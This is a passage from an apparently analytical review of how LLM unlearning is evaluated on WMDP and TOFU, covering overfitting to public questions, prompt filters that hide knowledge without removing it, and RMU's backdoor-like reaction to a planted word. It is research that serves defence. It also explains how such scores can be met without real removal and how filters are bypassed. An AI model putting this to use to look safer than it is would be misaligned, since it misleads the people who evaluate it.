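Treating the lowest score as the best makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 14.6 per cent in physics, 15.3 in law and 14.2 in economics after unlearning, and their table counts lower as better. A model that had only lost its knowledge of economics would score about 25. Even if the test had only 300 questions, the standard error at that level would be 2.5 points, so 14.2 is too low to be explained by sampling error. Either the model has kept enough information about the right answers to avoid them, or it now favours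 letters that are seldom correct. Their validation slice guards against choosing a setting that scored well by luck, but not against aiming for a score below what a model without the knowledge would get. It would be better to choose the setting whose score is closest to the accuracy floor.

Researchers could also choose their settings on the harmless MMLU subjects and then run the hazardous WMDP questions once, which would keep those questions out of the search entirely. But Yang and colleagues found that settings transfer poorly, so a method with settings chosen for economics might do badly on virology because of the settings rather than the method.

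### One test shared by a whole field

Even a team that runs its method on WMDP only once inherits choices that earlier teams made by looking at WMDP scores. It may reuse their choice of layer, loss function or way of preparing the forget corpus because papers reported that it worked. Ideas that failed to lower the score mostly went unpublished.

*Position* surveys the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list. WMDP or TOFU appeared in 31 per cent of them, about 22 papers, and four papers tested their methods on WMDP alone. Almost half used at least one of the five most popular benchmarks, and those papers had received more than 80 per cent of the citations. The survey doesn't claim to be exhaustive, and its counts cover only 2024. *Position* also argues that without held-out questions, anyone developing a method that processes the questions themselves, for example by filtering them,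 has to inspect the test.

Studies of older benchmarks give some reason to worry less. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and progress on the old photographs carried over to the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to somewhat harder photographs and found little sign that years of reuse had done harm. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of language models did worse on the new problems, but the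 strongest models showed little sign of overfitting.

The finding about luck applies to WMDP in principle, but less securely, because the standard error is 1.3 points on the WMDP biology questions, compared with about 0.2 on the 50,000 photographs researchers usually use to report ImageNet results. The finding that rankings were preserved is also less helpful, because the seven methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison had combined WMDP scores between 26.6 and 29.0 per cent after tuning, which left hardly any ranking to preserve.

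The more serious difference is that unlearning aims for a low score. A classifier can't reach 75 per cent on photographs from a thousand categories by accident, so a high score is good evidence of a real ability, however many times researchers have used the test. A low score can come from anything that goes wrong between reading a question and ranking four letters. The GSM8K result is a closer parallel to unlearning, because one likely cause of the drop was that test problems had leaked into the training data, and some unlearning methods train on the benchmark's own questions.

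A harder test set also has opposite effects in the two cases. The harder photographs made the classifiers look more overfitted than they were. If a new set of hazardous questions is harder than WMDP, an unlearned model will score lower on it, which may hide overfitting to the public questions. To detect that overfitting, researchers also need to test the original model on the new questions. They can then compare the share of the original model's score that the unlearned model retains on each set, instead of comparing raw accuracies.

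## Methods that recognise the test instead of removing the knowledge

A WMDP score near 25% can also come from a detector that checks each prompt and blocks or spoils the answer if the prompt seems to concern the forbidden subject. The knowledge stays in the model's weights. A perfect detector would lower WMDP accuracy to chance and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged, the result researchers usually describe as ideal unlearning.

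*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates two aims of "unlearning": removing the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, and suppressing information in its outputs. Filtering is a kind of suppression. WMDP accuracy depends only on outputs, so removal and suppression can produce the same score.

Even a sentence in the prompt can greatly lower the score. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instructed several models not to answer questions in the hazardous fields correctly. The instruction hardly changed Zephyr-7B's biology score, but it lowered that of the larger Yi-34B-Chat from 76.2 to 43.0 per cent. With a floor of 25, the retained share is 0.35, and deleting the sentence would restore the original model. The instruction was also imprecise, as it lowered Yi-34B-Chat's MMLU score by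 about 12 points.

### A name filter that solves TOFU

The simplest case comes from TOFU, a test in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors. Nearly every question-and-answer pair contains its author's full name. *Position* therefore uses a filter that searches the prompt and the response for the exact name of any author on the forget list. When the filter finds one, it replaces the response with a fixed apology.

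This filter blocked every forget question in two of TOFU's three versions and 99.7 per cent in the third, where it missed one pair that gave only the author's last name. It let all the other questions through, and the model answered them correctly. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier filter by the same group, which searched only the responses and caught 92 per cent in the largest version. The later filter did better because its designers made fuller use of how the test was written. A misspelt name or a nickname would defeat either filter.

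TOFU has one defence against this trick, a statistical comparison between the unlearned model and a second model that has never seen the authors to be forgotten. Researchers can train this second model because the authors are fictional. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would fail the comparison. WMDP has no such comparison model, so a filter only has to produce the right accuracy score.

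### How ECO works

Liu and colleagues' own method, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), applies a more sophisticated filter to WMDP. A small language model, trained as a classifier, estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to the forbidden subject. If the probability is below a threshold, the prompt goes to the main model unchanged. Otherwise ECO adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the main model's input, so the main model answers a garbled version of the question.

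The strength of the noise, $\sigma$, is the only thing that ECO has to tune besides the classifier. Liu and colleagues choose it to bring some measured score $m$ as close as possible to a target $\hat{v}$, the score expected of a model that never had the knowledge:

$$\sigma^{*} = \arg\min_{\sigma}\,\bigl|\,m(\sigma) - \hat{v}\,\bigr|$$

The ECO paper suggests random guessing as the target for multiple-choice questions. The method therefore aims directly at 25 per cent, and reaching that score does not show what the model knows. The noise was tuned once, on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, and the same setting was reused on 100 models.

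ECO changes none of a model's weights, yet its scores look better than those of any method that does. Zephyr-7B fell from 64.2 to 24.7 per cent on biology, a retained share of practically zero, and from 43.1 to 24.4 per cent on cybersecurity, while its MMLU score stayed at 58.9. DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion parameters, fell from 76.5 to 23.2 per cent on biology, and its MMLU score was also unchanged to one decimal place.

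### The line that gave the questions away

The unchanged MMLU scores are slightly suspicious because MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security, which are close to the WMDP subjects. A classifier that sorted questions by their content should have mistaken at least a few of these for WMDP questions.

*Position* traced the perfect separation to the test software, whose standard prompt opens with a line naming the question's topic. The topics named for MMLU differ from those named for WMDP; many of the neighbouring MMLU questions, for instance, come under headings such as "college biology". The classifier had learned to sort prompts by this line. When the researchers removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 per cent, even though it had only two classes to choose from.

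The collapse in accuracy matters more than the exact figure of 37, because a classifier that has lost its cue may put nearly everything into one class, and its accuracy then depends on the mix of questions in the test. The word "college" can't be the whole explanation, because only six of MMLU's 57 subjects have it in their names. Liu and colleagues later gave an explanation that fits better, which is that the classifiers relied on whatever subject the line named and did not use the question.

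*Position* attributes the failure to training on the test questions instead of the forget corpus, which the first version of ECO ignored. This is somewhat harsh on Liu and colleagues, who trained one classifier on a random tenth of the WMDP questions and another on 300 imitations written by GPT-4. Their main text describes only the imitations as training data for the WMDP results. They also noticed that most of their harmless training questions had no topic line, so a classifier might have learned to treat any prompt with one as hazardous. They prevented this by adding harmless questions with topic lines, but the classifier could still rely on the topic named.

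Testing on unseen questions did not expose the problem, because the unseen WMDP questions all came with the same revealing line as the training questions. The classifier trained on 397 WMDP questions made no mistakes on the other 3,571 and raised no false alarms on 41,297 questions from eleven general benchmarks.

### What the later version changed

This criticism concerns the first version of the ECO paper, from June 2024. In a later version, Liu and colleagues accept the criticism and describe a new classifier. To build it, they used a large language model to write 3,000 questions from the official WMDP corpora, left out the topic line during training, and started from a small model that Meta had built to screen content.

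The revised error rates are more believable because they are no longer perfect. The classifier trained on synthetic questions misses 0.9 per cent of WMDP questions and wrongly flags 0.7 per cent of the general ones. Liu and colleagues also rewrote hazardous prompts by hand to test whether a classifier with extra training on varied prompts would still catch them. It missed 1.0 per cent of the rephrased prompts and 3.5 per cent of those with jailbreak-style additions. A classifier that relied only on the test software's wording could not catch these prompts so reliably, so the new one probably responds to the subject of a question.

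The headline WMDP and MMLU scores are the same in both versions. At the new error rates, Zephyr-7B's biology score should rise by about 0.4 points and its MMLU score should fall by about 0.2. The MMLU score still matches the original model's to the decimal, which suggests that the table comes from the old classifier, but a rerun would give almost the same scores.

The repair makes ECO a better filter, but it still doesn't remove the knowledge. *Position* shows this with a test on TOFU that puts two questions into one prompt, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. In one example, ECO's classifier judged the whole prompt harmless, and the model correctly named both authors. More often, the classifier flagged the whole prompt, and neither question was answered. ECO makes one decision per prompt, so it can't block only one of the questions. A model that no longer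 knew about the first author would get the first question wrong and the second one right, as a model retrained without that author did.

### A filter that passes a held-out test

*Position* also reports a filter that the group built to see how well a plain classifier would do on WMDP. The filter is a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, on top of the open model LLaMA-2-7B.

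The researchers first trained it on the WMDP corpora, the texts that unlearning methods are supposed to use. It then did no better than random on the benchmark questions. They suspect that scraped articles look too different from multiple-choice questions, so they randomly split the WMDP and MMLU questions in half, trained it on one half and tested it on the other.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
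|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Filter, all questions | 32.8 | 40.5 | 38.2 | 50.0 | 55.7 |
| Filter, held-out half | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 49.4 | 54.1 |

On biology, the filter nearly matches RMU's score and does far less damage to ordinary virology, at the price of a few more points on MMLU as a whole. It does poorly on cybersecurity. If a flagged question scores at chance and the missed questions are as easy as the rest, accuracy after filtering is

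$$a = (1-f)\,a_0 + 25f,$$

where $a_0$ is the original accuracy and $f$ the share of hazardous questions that the filter flags. Putting this into the definition of the retained share gives simply $1-f$. For a filter, in other words, the retained share is its miss rate and has nothing to do with knowledge. On these assumptions, the classifier caught about 83 per cent of the held-out biology questions but only 22 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

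A method that had memorised its training questions should do worse on new ones, but in the last two rows the held-out biology score is 1.1 points lower, which is better for an unlearning method. The difference is well within sampling error. If the original model does equally well on both sets, the overfitting gap is about −0.03. A researcher who relied on this check would conclude that the model had lost the knowledge in general, when all of it was still there.

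A random split can reveal fit to individual questions but not fit to the format, because both halves have four lettered options and come from the same question writers, with the same habits of phrasing. A classifier can use any of these to recognise a new item. The failed first attempt suggests that the format matters, since the corpora and the questions covered the same subjects, yet what the classifier learned from one kind of text did not carry over to the other. After Liu and colleagues rewrote the corpora as questions, a classifier trained on them worked, though it was also more capable than a linear one.

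*Position* therefore recommends held-out questions in formats that developers have not seen, such as short written answers. A filter that had learned only to spot four-option questions would let these through.

### One wrong answer choice

RMU has no separate classifier, but it may contain something similar in its weights. To test this, *Position* took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19 and a common term in the forget corpus. A question about the largest planet might then offer Mars, Jupiter, SARS-CoV-2 and Venus. *Position* left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new choice might have been correct.

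The change should make a question easier, if anything, because a virus is an obviously wrong answer to a question about planets. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored higher on the altered questions. After RMU, overall MMLU accuracy on them dropped by about 28 points, to near chance, and college biology dropped by almost 30. With a variant of RMU that adds training against attacks on the model's activations, accuracy fell below chance in every category tested.

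The same RMU model answers about 57 per cent of MMLU questions correctly when the virus isn't mentioned, so missing knowledge can't explain this result. The more likely explanation is RMU's training, which pushes the activations of every token in hazardous text towards a random direction. Words that are frequent in the forget corpus may then trigger that push wherever they appear. Later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones, so the disturbance can reach the end of the prompt, where the evaluator compares the four answer letters.

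Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model answers the altered question almost at random or favours the planted virus option. The RMU variant's below-chance scores hint at some preference for that option, because random guessing would give about 25% accuracy. In either case, an unrelated word changes the model's answer.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. In their account, unlearning plants the trigger by accident. They assume that a word from the forget corpus adds a small random shift, with variance $\eta$, to the model's activations $z$ on an ordinary question, and derive the resulting change $\Delta$ in the output:

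$$z' = z + \epsilon,\quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta\, J^{\top} J)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how strongly each output responds to each activation. The more the stray word disturbs the activations, the more the scores of the four letters vary, and the more often a wrong letter scores highest. The assumption is a simplification for RMU, which pushes activations in one fixed direction, although Dang and colleagues observed shifts roughly centred on zero. They conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge, and extend the claim to methods such as NPO that train on a model's outputs.

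The evidence on multiple-choice questions doesn't fully support that extension. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) repeated the distractor test with a long list of terms from the WMDP forget corpus instead of a single term. RMU's MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent, but accuracy with gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than a point. Hu and colleagues suggest that these two methods make the hazardous terms improbable, which helps the model reject them as answers. The comparison doesn't control for how much each method lowered the WMDP score, so weaker unlearning may explain part of the difference.

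RMU may have lost only 11 points in this test, instead of 28, because the reaction is strongest to the most frequent words and a long list contains many rare ones. That explanation would also fit Pal and colleagues' finding that a list of technical terms, without any facts, is enough to produce most of RMU's drop on biology.

WMDP biology questions are full of such terms, so some of RMU's low score on them could come from the same disturbance that spoils the question about planets, whether or not the model retains the knowledge. The distractor test can't show how much, because a model could have both lost the knowledge and become sensitive to the words. Removing the sensitivity wouldn't show it either. Dang and colleagues add a little random noise to activations on harmless text during training, and report that stray words then disrupt the model less while its forgetting scores remain about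 as good.

### When a filter is a legitimate safeguard

Filters can still be useful. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, calls suppression the more pragmatic option, because full removal is hard to guarantee and may damage the model. If users can reach a model only through a company's servers, they see only its outputs, so a filter that reliably blocks hazardous answers protects the public even if the knowledge is still in the weights. Thaker and colleagues make this argument and add that nobody had conclusively shown that fine-tuning, the further training most unlearning methods use to change a model, is more robust than prompting or filtering. A filter also leaves the model's other abilities intact, and a company could switch it off for a virologist with approved access.

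The argument depends on who is using the model. Thaker and colleagues assume users who are "honest but curious" and don't try to get round the filter. Liu and colleagues likewise say that ECO doesn't address determined adversaries. Someone planning a biological attack would probably try to get round the filter, and the original case for unlearning was that a jailbreak can't extract what a model no longer has. A filter leaves the knowledge in the model, so its developers need to test it against people who are trying to defeat it.

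Liu and colleagues acknowledge that filters such as ECO also fail completely once the weights are public, because a user who runs the model can leave out the classifier. RMU's disturbance is at least part of the weights, so it is released with them.

*Position* recommends calling the blocking of harmful topics "censorship" or "alignment" and reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. A more neutral word than "censorship" might catch on more easily, but the distinction is useful in practice. A WMDP score of 24.7 doesn't show how many hazardous requests a method misses or how many harmless ones it blocks on prompts written the way people actually write them. Developers who call their method a filter would have to report both numbers.

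## Held-out and private questions

The most direct check for overfitting is to score an unlearned model on questions that nobody used to build or tune the method. Li and colleagues had such a set from the start because their experts judged 122 of the biology questions too sensitive to publish.

### The 122 private questions

Li and colleagues scored Zephyr-7B on the private questions before and after RMU. The model's score on the public biology questions had fallen from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent. Its private scores, which the paper plots but does not state in its text, were similar to the public ones both times. They concluded that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy measurement for hazardous knowledge". In the announcement of the first release, when the method was still CUT, they had made the stronger claim that unlearning the public material also removes the knowledge behind the private questions.

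The result rules out the simplest kind of overfitting, in which RMU affects only the published questions. In that case, the model would still have answered about 78 of the 122 private questions correctly, whereas a score similar to its public one corresponds to about 38 correct answers.

Smaller differences are another matter. If the true accuracy on both sets is 30 per cent, the standard error on 122 questions is 4.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

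$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{122} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{1273}} \approx 0.043.$$

A 95 per cent interval therefore extends about 8.5 points either way. If the private scores matched the public ones exactly, the retained share on the private questions would be 0.16, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.38, so the model could have kept more than a third of its margin over chance. A model that guessed every answer would get 38 or more right about 7 per cent of the time.

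About 430 private questions would narrow the interval to 5 points either way, and about 3,000 would narrow it to 3. WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 3,668 questions, or about $55 each, so 430 questions would cost roughly $24,000.

A larger set of private questions from the same project would still share most of its features with the public set. The private questions have the same four-option format, so a method that only disrupts the choice among four letters would lower both scores. If the forget corpus includes the papers behind both the private and public questions, a method fitted to those papers would also pass the private test. The linear filter that left all of Zephyr-7B's knowledge in place did equally well on questions that were not used to fit it.

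The word "proxy" also covers two claims. The first is that a model that loses the public knowledge also loses the more dangerous knowledge. The drop in scores on the private questions supports this for RMU, within the limits above. The second is that public scores correlate with private ones across models in general, and the evidence for this is one small model in two conditions. Private scores for ten models of different sizes and makers would test the second claim much better, without requiring any unlearning.

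### What each kind of split can detect

Researchers who have no private questions can divide the public ones. What they learn depends on how they divide them.

| Split | What is new in the test questions | Fit it can reveal | Fit it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random question | The items themselves | Single questions, lucky settings | Sources, format, scoring rule |
| Fact | The facts tested | Facts learned from a differently worded question | Sources, format, scoring rule |
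| Source paper | The papers behind the questions | Sources | Format, writers' habits |
| Subtopic | A whole category of knowledge | Removal limited to the listed topics | Format, writers' habits |
| Author | The people who wrote the questions | Phrasing and typical wrong answers | Format, if both groups use four options |
| Answer format | The way the model must answer | Format, scoring rule | Single facts, sources |
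| Fully private | Nobody outside has seen the questions | Training or tuning on the test, including by earlier teams | Anything the private and public questions share |

The random split is the easiest, and it already improves on *EvoMU*, which trains and tests on the same biology questions. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) randomly divides the questions in each of the three WMDP subjects into four parts. The method uses 20 per cent of the questions to locate the relevant parts of the model, 30 per cent to estimate which directions in its activations carry the capability, and 30 per cent to harden the result. It uses the last 20 per cent only to measure forgetting at the end. This final test has about 255 questions for biology, 397 for cybersecurity and 82 for chemistry. At 30 per cent accuracy, the standard errors are 2.9, 2.3 and 5.1 points respectively, so the chemistry result is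 less precise than the private test of 2024.

Splitting the questions by source paper matters most in biology, where the questions are closely related to the training texts and a random split doesn't remove that link. To split them this way, researchers would need to know which paper each question came from, remove the papers behind half the questions from the forget corpus, and test on that half.

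A subtopic split could use WMDP's own categories. Biology has six, so developers could give a method the texts for five and test it on the sixth. The dual-use virology category has 228 questions, which gives a standard error of 3 points. But a high score on the held-out category would be harder to interpret than a high score under a random split. The method may have overfitted to the five categories, or it may have removed what its developers intended and left a different subject alone. In the baking example, removing all knowledge of bread but none of pastry is overfitting only if the goal was to remove pastry too.

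After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored almost at chance on MMLU's virology questions. This is not a clean test on questions by different authors, because four of MMLU's authors also worked on WMDP. The MMLU questions are also easier and less hazardous than WMDP's.

Li and colleagues propose another source of new questions: scientific papers published after a model's training data ends. They wanted to separate understanding from memory, because many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Newer papers suit that purpose better than they suit testing unlearning, because a model that wasn't trained on a paper's findings has little knowledge of them to remove. Its score before unlearning would already be near the floor, so the retained share would be one small number divided by another.

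Researchers also have to keep the test questions out of the search for settings. Sondej and colleagues withheld half of their questions from a simulated attacker, but they used the same half to choose settings. For each method, they ran 30 trials to minimise the probability of correct answers to those questions after the attack, then reported the average of the ten best trials. They acknowledge that this is optimistic for every method. Their own method kept most of its lead when they repeated the comparison with the median trial, which answers the worry about luck in the comparison. An unbiased estimate of how much hazardous knowledge each tuned model retains would still need another set of questions that the search never used.

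### How duplicates spoil a random split

A random split assumes that the questions are separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose a baking test contains these two:

> Which sugar can ordinary baker's yeast not ferment?
> Ordinary baker's yeast is unable to ferment which of these sugars?

If two questions test the same fact, and one goes into the training part and the other into the test part, a method that removes only the facts it trains on will lower the score on both. The researcher will mistake this for removal that extends to new questions.

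The size of the error is easy to work out for an extreme case. Imagine a method that forgets every fact in its training questions and nothing else. On facts it has never met, its retained share is 1. Now suppose that the questions come in groups of $k$ that test the same fact, and that a random share $p$ of all questions goes into training. The model can still answer a test question only if none of the other $k-1$ questions in its group went into training, so

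$$\text{apparent retained share} \approx (1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With pairs and an even split, the result is 0.5. If 80 per cent of the questions go into training, as in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, the result is 0.2 for pairs and 0.04 for groups of three, so a method that cannot generalise would appear to succeed almost completely.

WMDP is not a bad benchmark, but it contains duplicate questions. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a cleaned version, WMDP-Deduped. Its experiment needed independent facts because an attacker retrains an unlearned model on some facts and tries to recover others. In the paper's examples of duplicates, one pair of cybersecurity questions has identical wording and another differs only in word order.

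They started from the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions and left out chemistry. To remove questions that test a skill, which often share a template, they searched for phrases such as "What is the output". They then looked for duplicates with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way:

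$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Deeb and Roger compared questions with questions and answers with answers, using a threshold of 0.7 for cybersecurity and 0.6 for biology. They also read pairs just below the thresholds to check that these did not seem to test the same fact.

Only 785 of the 3,260 questions remained, about a quarter. The thresholds were deliberately strict, and Deeb and Roger say that most of the 2,475 excluded questions were false positives. If fewer than half of the exclusions were justified, duplicates and skill questions together make up less than 38 per cent of the full set. A method that made a model forget only the training questions would then still show a retained share of at least 0.62 on a random test set. Duplicates in WMDP can therefore make such a method look considerably better than it is, but not completely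 successful. The 38 per cent limit is a rough figure for both subjects together, and the proportion of such questions may be higher in cybersecurity, where many questions test a skill.

Cleaning the benchmark makes its scores less precise. Deeb and Roger divide the 785 questions into five parts of 157 and test on one part at a time, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points at 30 per cent accuracy. Even when they average two runs with different test parts, the 95 per cent interval can extend 5.5 points either way. Scores on WMDP-Deduped also aren't comparable with scores on WMDP, because removing the skill questions changes what the cybersecurity part tests.

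For MMLU, they avoided the problem by grouping its subjects into ten categories that share little information and placing each whole category on one side of the split. Two versions of the same question would almost always fall in the same category. This is a sensible default for any test with clear subjects, though WMDP's six biology categories are more closely related than, say, law and physics.

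### Economics, law and physics

A method can also be fitted to the topic on which its designers developed it. To test for this, and to give other researchers harmless tasks to practise on, Li and colleagues built three more unlearning tasks from MMLU. In each, the model had to forget one subject (economics, law or physics) while keeping the rest.

The forget corpora came from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level. The team split them into paragraphs and left out most equations and exercises. For each subject, it also tracked a related one that the model should keep: econometrics for economics, jurisprudence for law and mathematics for physics. The results with Zephyr-7B and RMU were as follows.

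| Subject removed | Its score, before and after | Retained share | Neighbouring subject, before and after | All of MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | 0.07 | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | 0.09 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | 0.14 | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |

RMU lowered all three MMLU scores nearly to chance, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to biology or hacking. These tests are also better separated from the text used for unlearning than the private test is. The MMLU questions were four years old when RMU appeared, and the published account doesn't link the textbooks to the question writers' sources, though some of the same people worked on both MMLU and RMU. If the team searched for new settings for each subject, the results show that the method works across subjects, but not that a single choice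 of settings does.

The results in neighbouring subjects are less favourable. The jurisprudence score fell by 34 points, which Li and colleagues describe as significant degradation. They call the change in mathematics small, and it is small in points, but RMU removed more than half of the 9.6 points by which Zephyr-7B had originally exceeded chance. Physics is also a weak test, because the model knew too little of it to lose much. Some of the fall in the overall MMLU score is intended, because that score includes the subject the model was supposed to forget.

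All three tests offer four options and count the most likely letter as the model's answer, so they are no better than the 122 private questions at revealing a fit to that format. But they are safe to publish, so anyone can rewrite an economics question as an essay question, give it to the unlearned model and print the full answer, which nobody should do with the hazardous material.

### The case for and against private sets

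A private question set helps prevent a whole field from slowly fitting its methods to the benchmark. Earlier teams can't have used scores they never saw to choose a layer or a loss function, and the questions can't leak into the training data of later models. A private set can also contain material that nobody should publish. The public WMDP questions deliberately cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge, so only a restricted test can directly measure whether the dangerous knowledge itself is gone.

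Li and colleagues described the drawbacks of private evaluations when they explained why they were publishing WMDP. They wrote that developers' own evaluations were private, manual and highly specific. Such tests cover a few routes to harm, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe across the many others. Li and colleagues' main argument was that private benchmarking holds back research, since people outside a company can't develop methods against a test they can't run. WMDP's use in dozens of papers suggests they were right that researchers wanted a public benchmark.

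Outsiders also can't find the mistakes in a private set. Researchers discovered WMDP's duplicates and the revealing line in its standard prompt because they could read the questions and run the software. The 122 private questions may have similar faults. Li and colleagues base their claim that WMDP is a good proxy on these questions, the only part of their data that outsiders can't inspect.

Outside review can replace some of this scrutiny. In 2025 OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was among the outside reviewers. OpenAI initially gave them an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of an older model that it had trained in the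 same way. A reviewer can use such material to criticise the procedure, but this is a weaker check than running the questions. METR notes that it did not try to assess the model's capabilities as a whole.

A private question set also becomes less private with use. Each time a developer receives a score and adjusts the method, the set becomes a little more like a validation set, even if the developer never reads a question. Testing a model on a company's servers also means sending the questions to that company. The holder of a private set could limit how often each team may submit a model, and could publish the number of questions, the subjects, the answer format and the score before unlearning. Publishing these details would not reveal hazardous content, and it would let readers calculate the margin of error.

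### Restricted tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some developers had turned from unlearning to data filtering, which removes hazardous documents before a model trains on them. Much of the published evidence on how well filtering works also comes from WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for models with public weights, scored its models on subsets of WMDP's public biology questions.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7 per cent without the filter and 30.8 per cent with it. They divide the filtered model's margin over chance (25 per cent) by the unfiltered model's, which gives a retained share of 0.67. They also compared filters and thresholds on the same WMDP questions, so this figure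 may make the filter they chose look more effective than it is.

One of Chen and colleagues' test results did not carry over to training. To compare classifiers before the expensive training runs, they had a language model answer WMDP questions and harmless science questions, and used the answers as sample documents. A large model given only instructions was best at telling the two kinds apart. But when they added it to their filter as a second step and trained on real documents, hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect that the sample documents differed too much from real ones.

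OpenAI did run its own internal tests on its filtered gpt-oss models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI filtered their training data for hazardous biology, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The paper still describes the models as "generally very capable" on OpenAI's biology evaluations at long written answers and at identifying tacit laboratory knowledge. gpt-oss-120b also does well on public questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it scores 86.3 per cent on WMDP biology, level with Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4 and a little above Qwen3-Coder at 83.2. Nobody can say how much the filter removed without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, but the models evidently still had a great deal of the knowledge.

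The best-known restricted biology tests come from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation where several of WMDP's authors worked. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three that are not public: World Class Bio, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. SecureBio licenses evaluations to several leading developers and has also supplied them with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering. If a developer filters by SecureBio's list and then takes SecureBio's test, the test can't reveal dangers that the list overlooked, even though every question is secret.

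In April 2026 SecureBio ran these tests on an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 64.7 per cent on the human pathogen test and 53.2 per cent on World Class Bio, and outscored almost all the experts who took them. SecureBio does not describe the model as unlearned, so these scores aren't evidence about removal, but they show two difficulties in testing it.

World Class Bio has only 96 questions. SecureBio reports the model's score on it with a margin of 0.6 points, which comes from asking the same questions many times. Repetition averages out variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which questions the experts chose to write. If each answer is either right or wrong, that effect alone gives the score a standard error of about 5 points.

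Refusals also make the answers hard to score. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the human pathogen questions and did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong would make Opus 4 appear to lack the knowledge, but leaving them out would base its score on the few questions it answered, which are probably untypical. An unlearned model that answers hazardous questions with gibberish or an apology would raise the same problem.

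The human pathogen test remains in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, gives scores between 48.3 and 61 per cent for 13 models, against 31 per cent for human experts, who answered only the questions in their own fields. Current models' scores could therefore fall substantially after removal. None of these reports compares the same model's answers to private hazardous questions before and after removal, as Li and colleagues did in 2024.

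## The same facts asked in other words and formats

Held-out questions cannot show whether the removal was fitted to the benchmark's wording or format if they have the same form as the public ones. Another test is to ask about the same facts in a different form. A model that no longer knows that baker's yeast can't ferment lactose should fail the question when it is asked as a poem, in Turkish or without answer choices, just as it fails the published version.

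### What a fair rewording test needs

The new question has to test the same fact and have the same single right answer, which is easy to get wrong. For example, someone removing the technical terms from the yeast question might write "Which of these sugars is no use in bread?" Lactose is a doubtful answer to that question, because unfermented milk sugar helps the crust brown.

The original model also has to be able to answer the new version. Suppose it scores 64 per cent on plain baking questions and 50 on the same questions written as poems, and the unlearned model scores 31 and 29. With a floor of 25, the retained share is 6/39, or 0.15, on the plain questions and 4/25, or 0.16, on the poems. These shares are about the same, so the unlearned model scores lower on the poems because they are harder, not because the removal was more thorough.

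Evaluators should also score both versions by the same rule and publish the result for every rewording they tried, since the highest of many scores is partly luck.

Rewordings chosen in advance show whether a score depends on the form of the question. An attack, in which someone searches for any input that makes a model reveal hazardous material, measures the worst case instead.

### Two methods with the same public score

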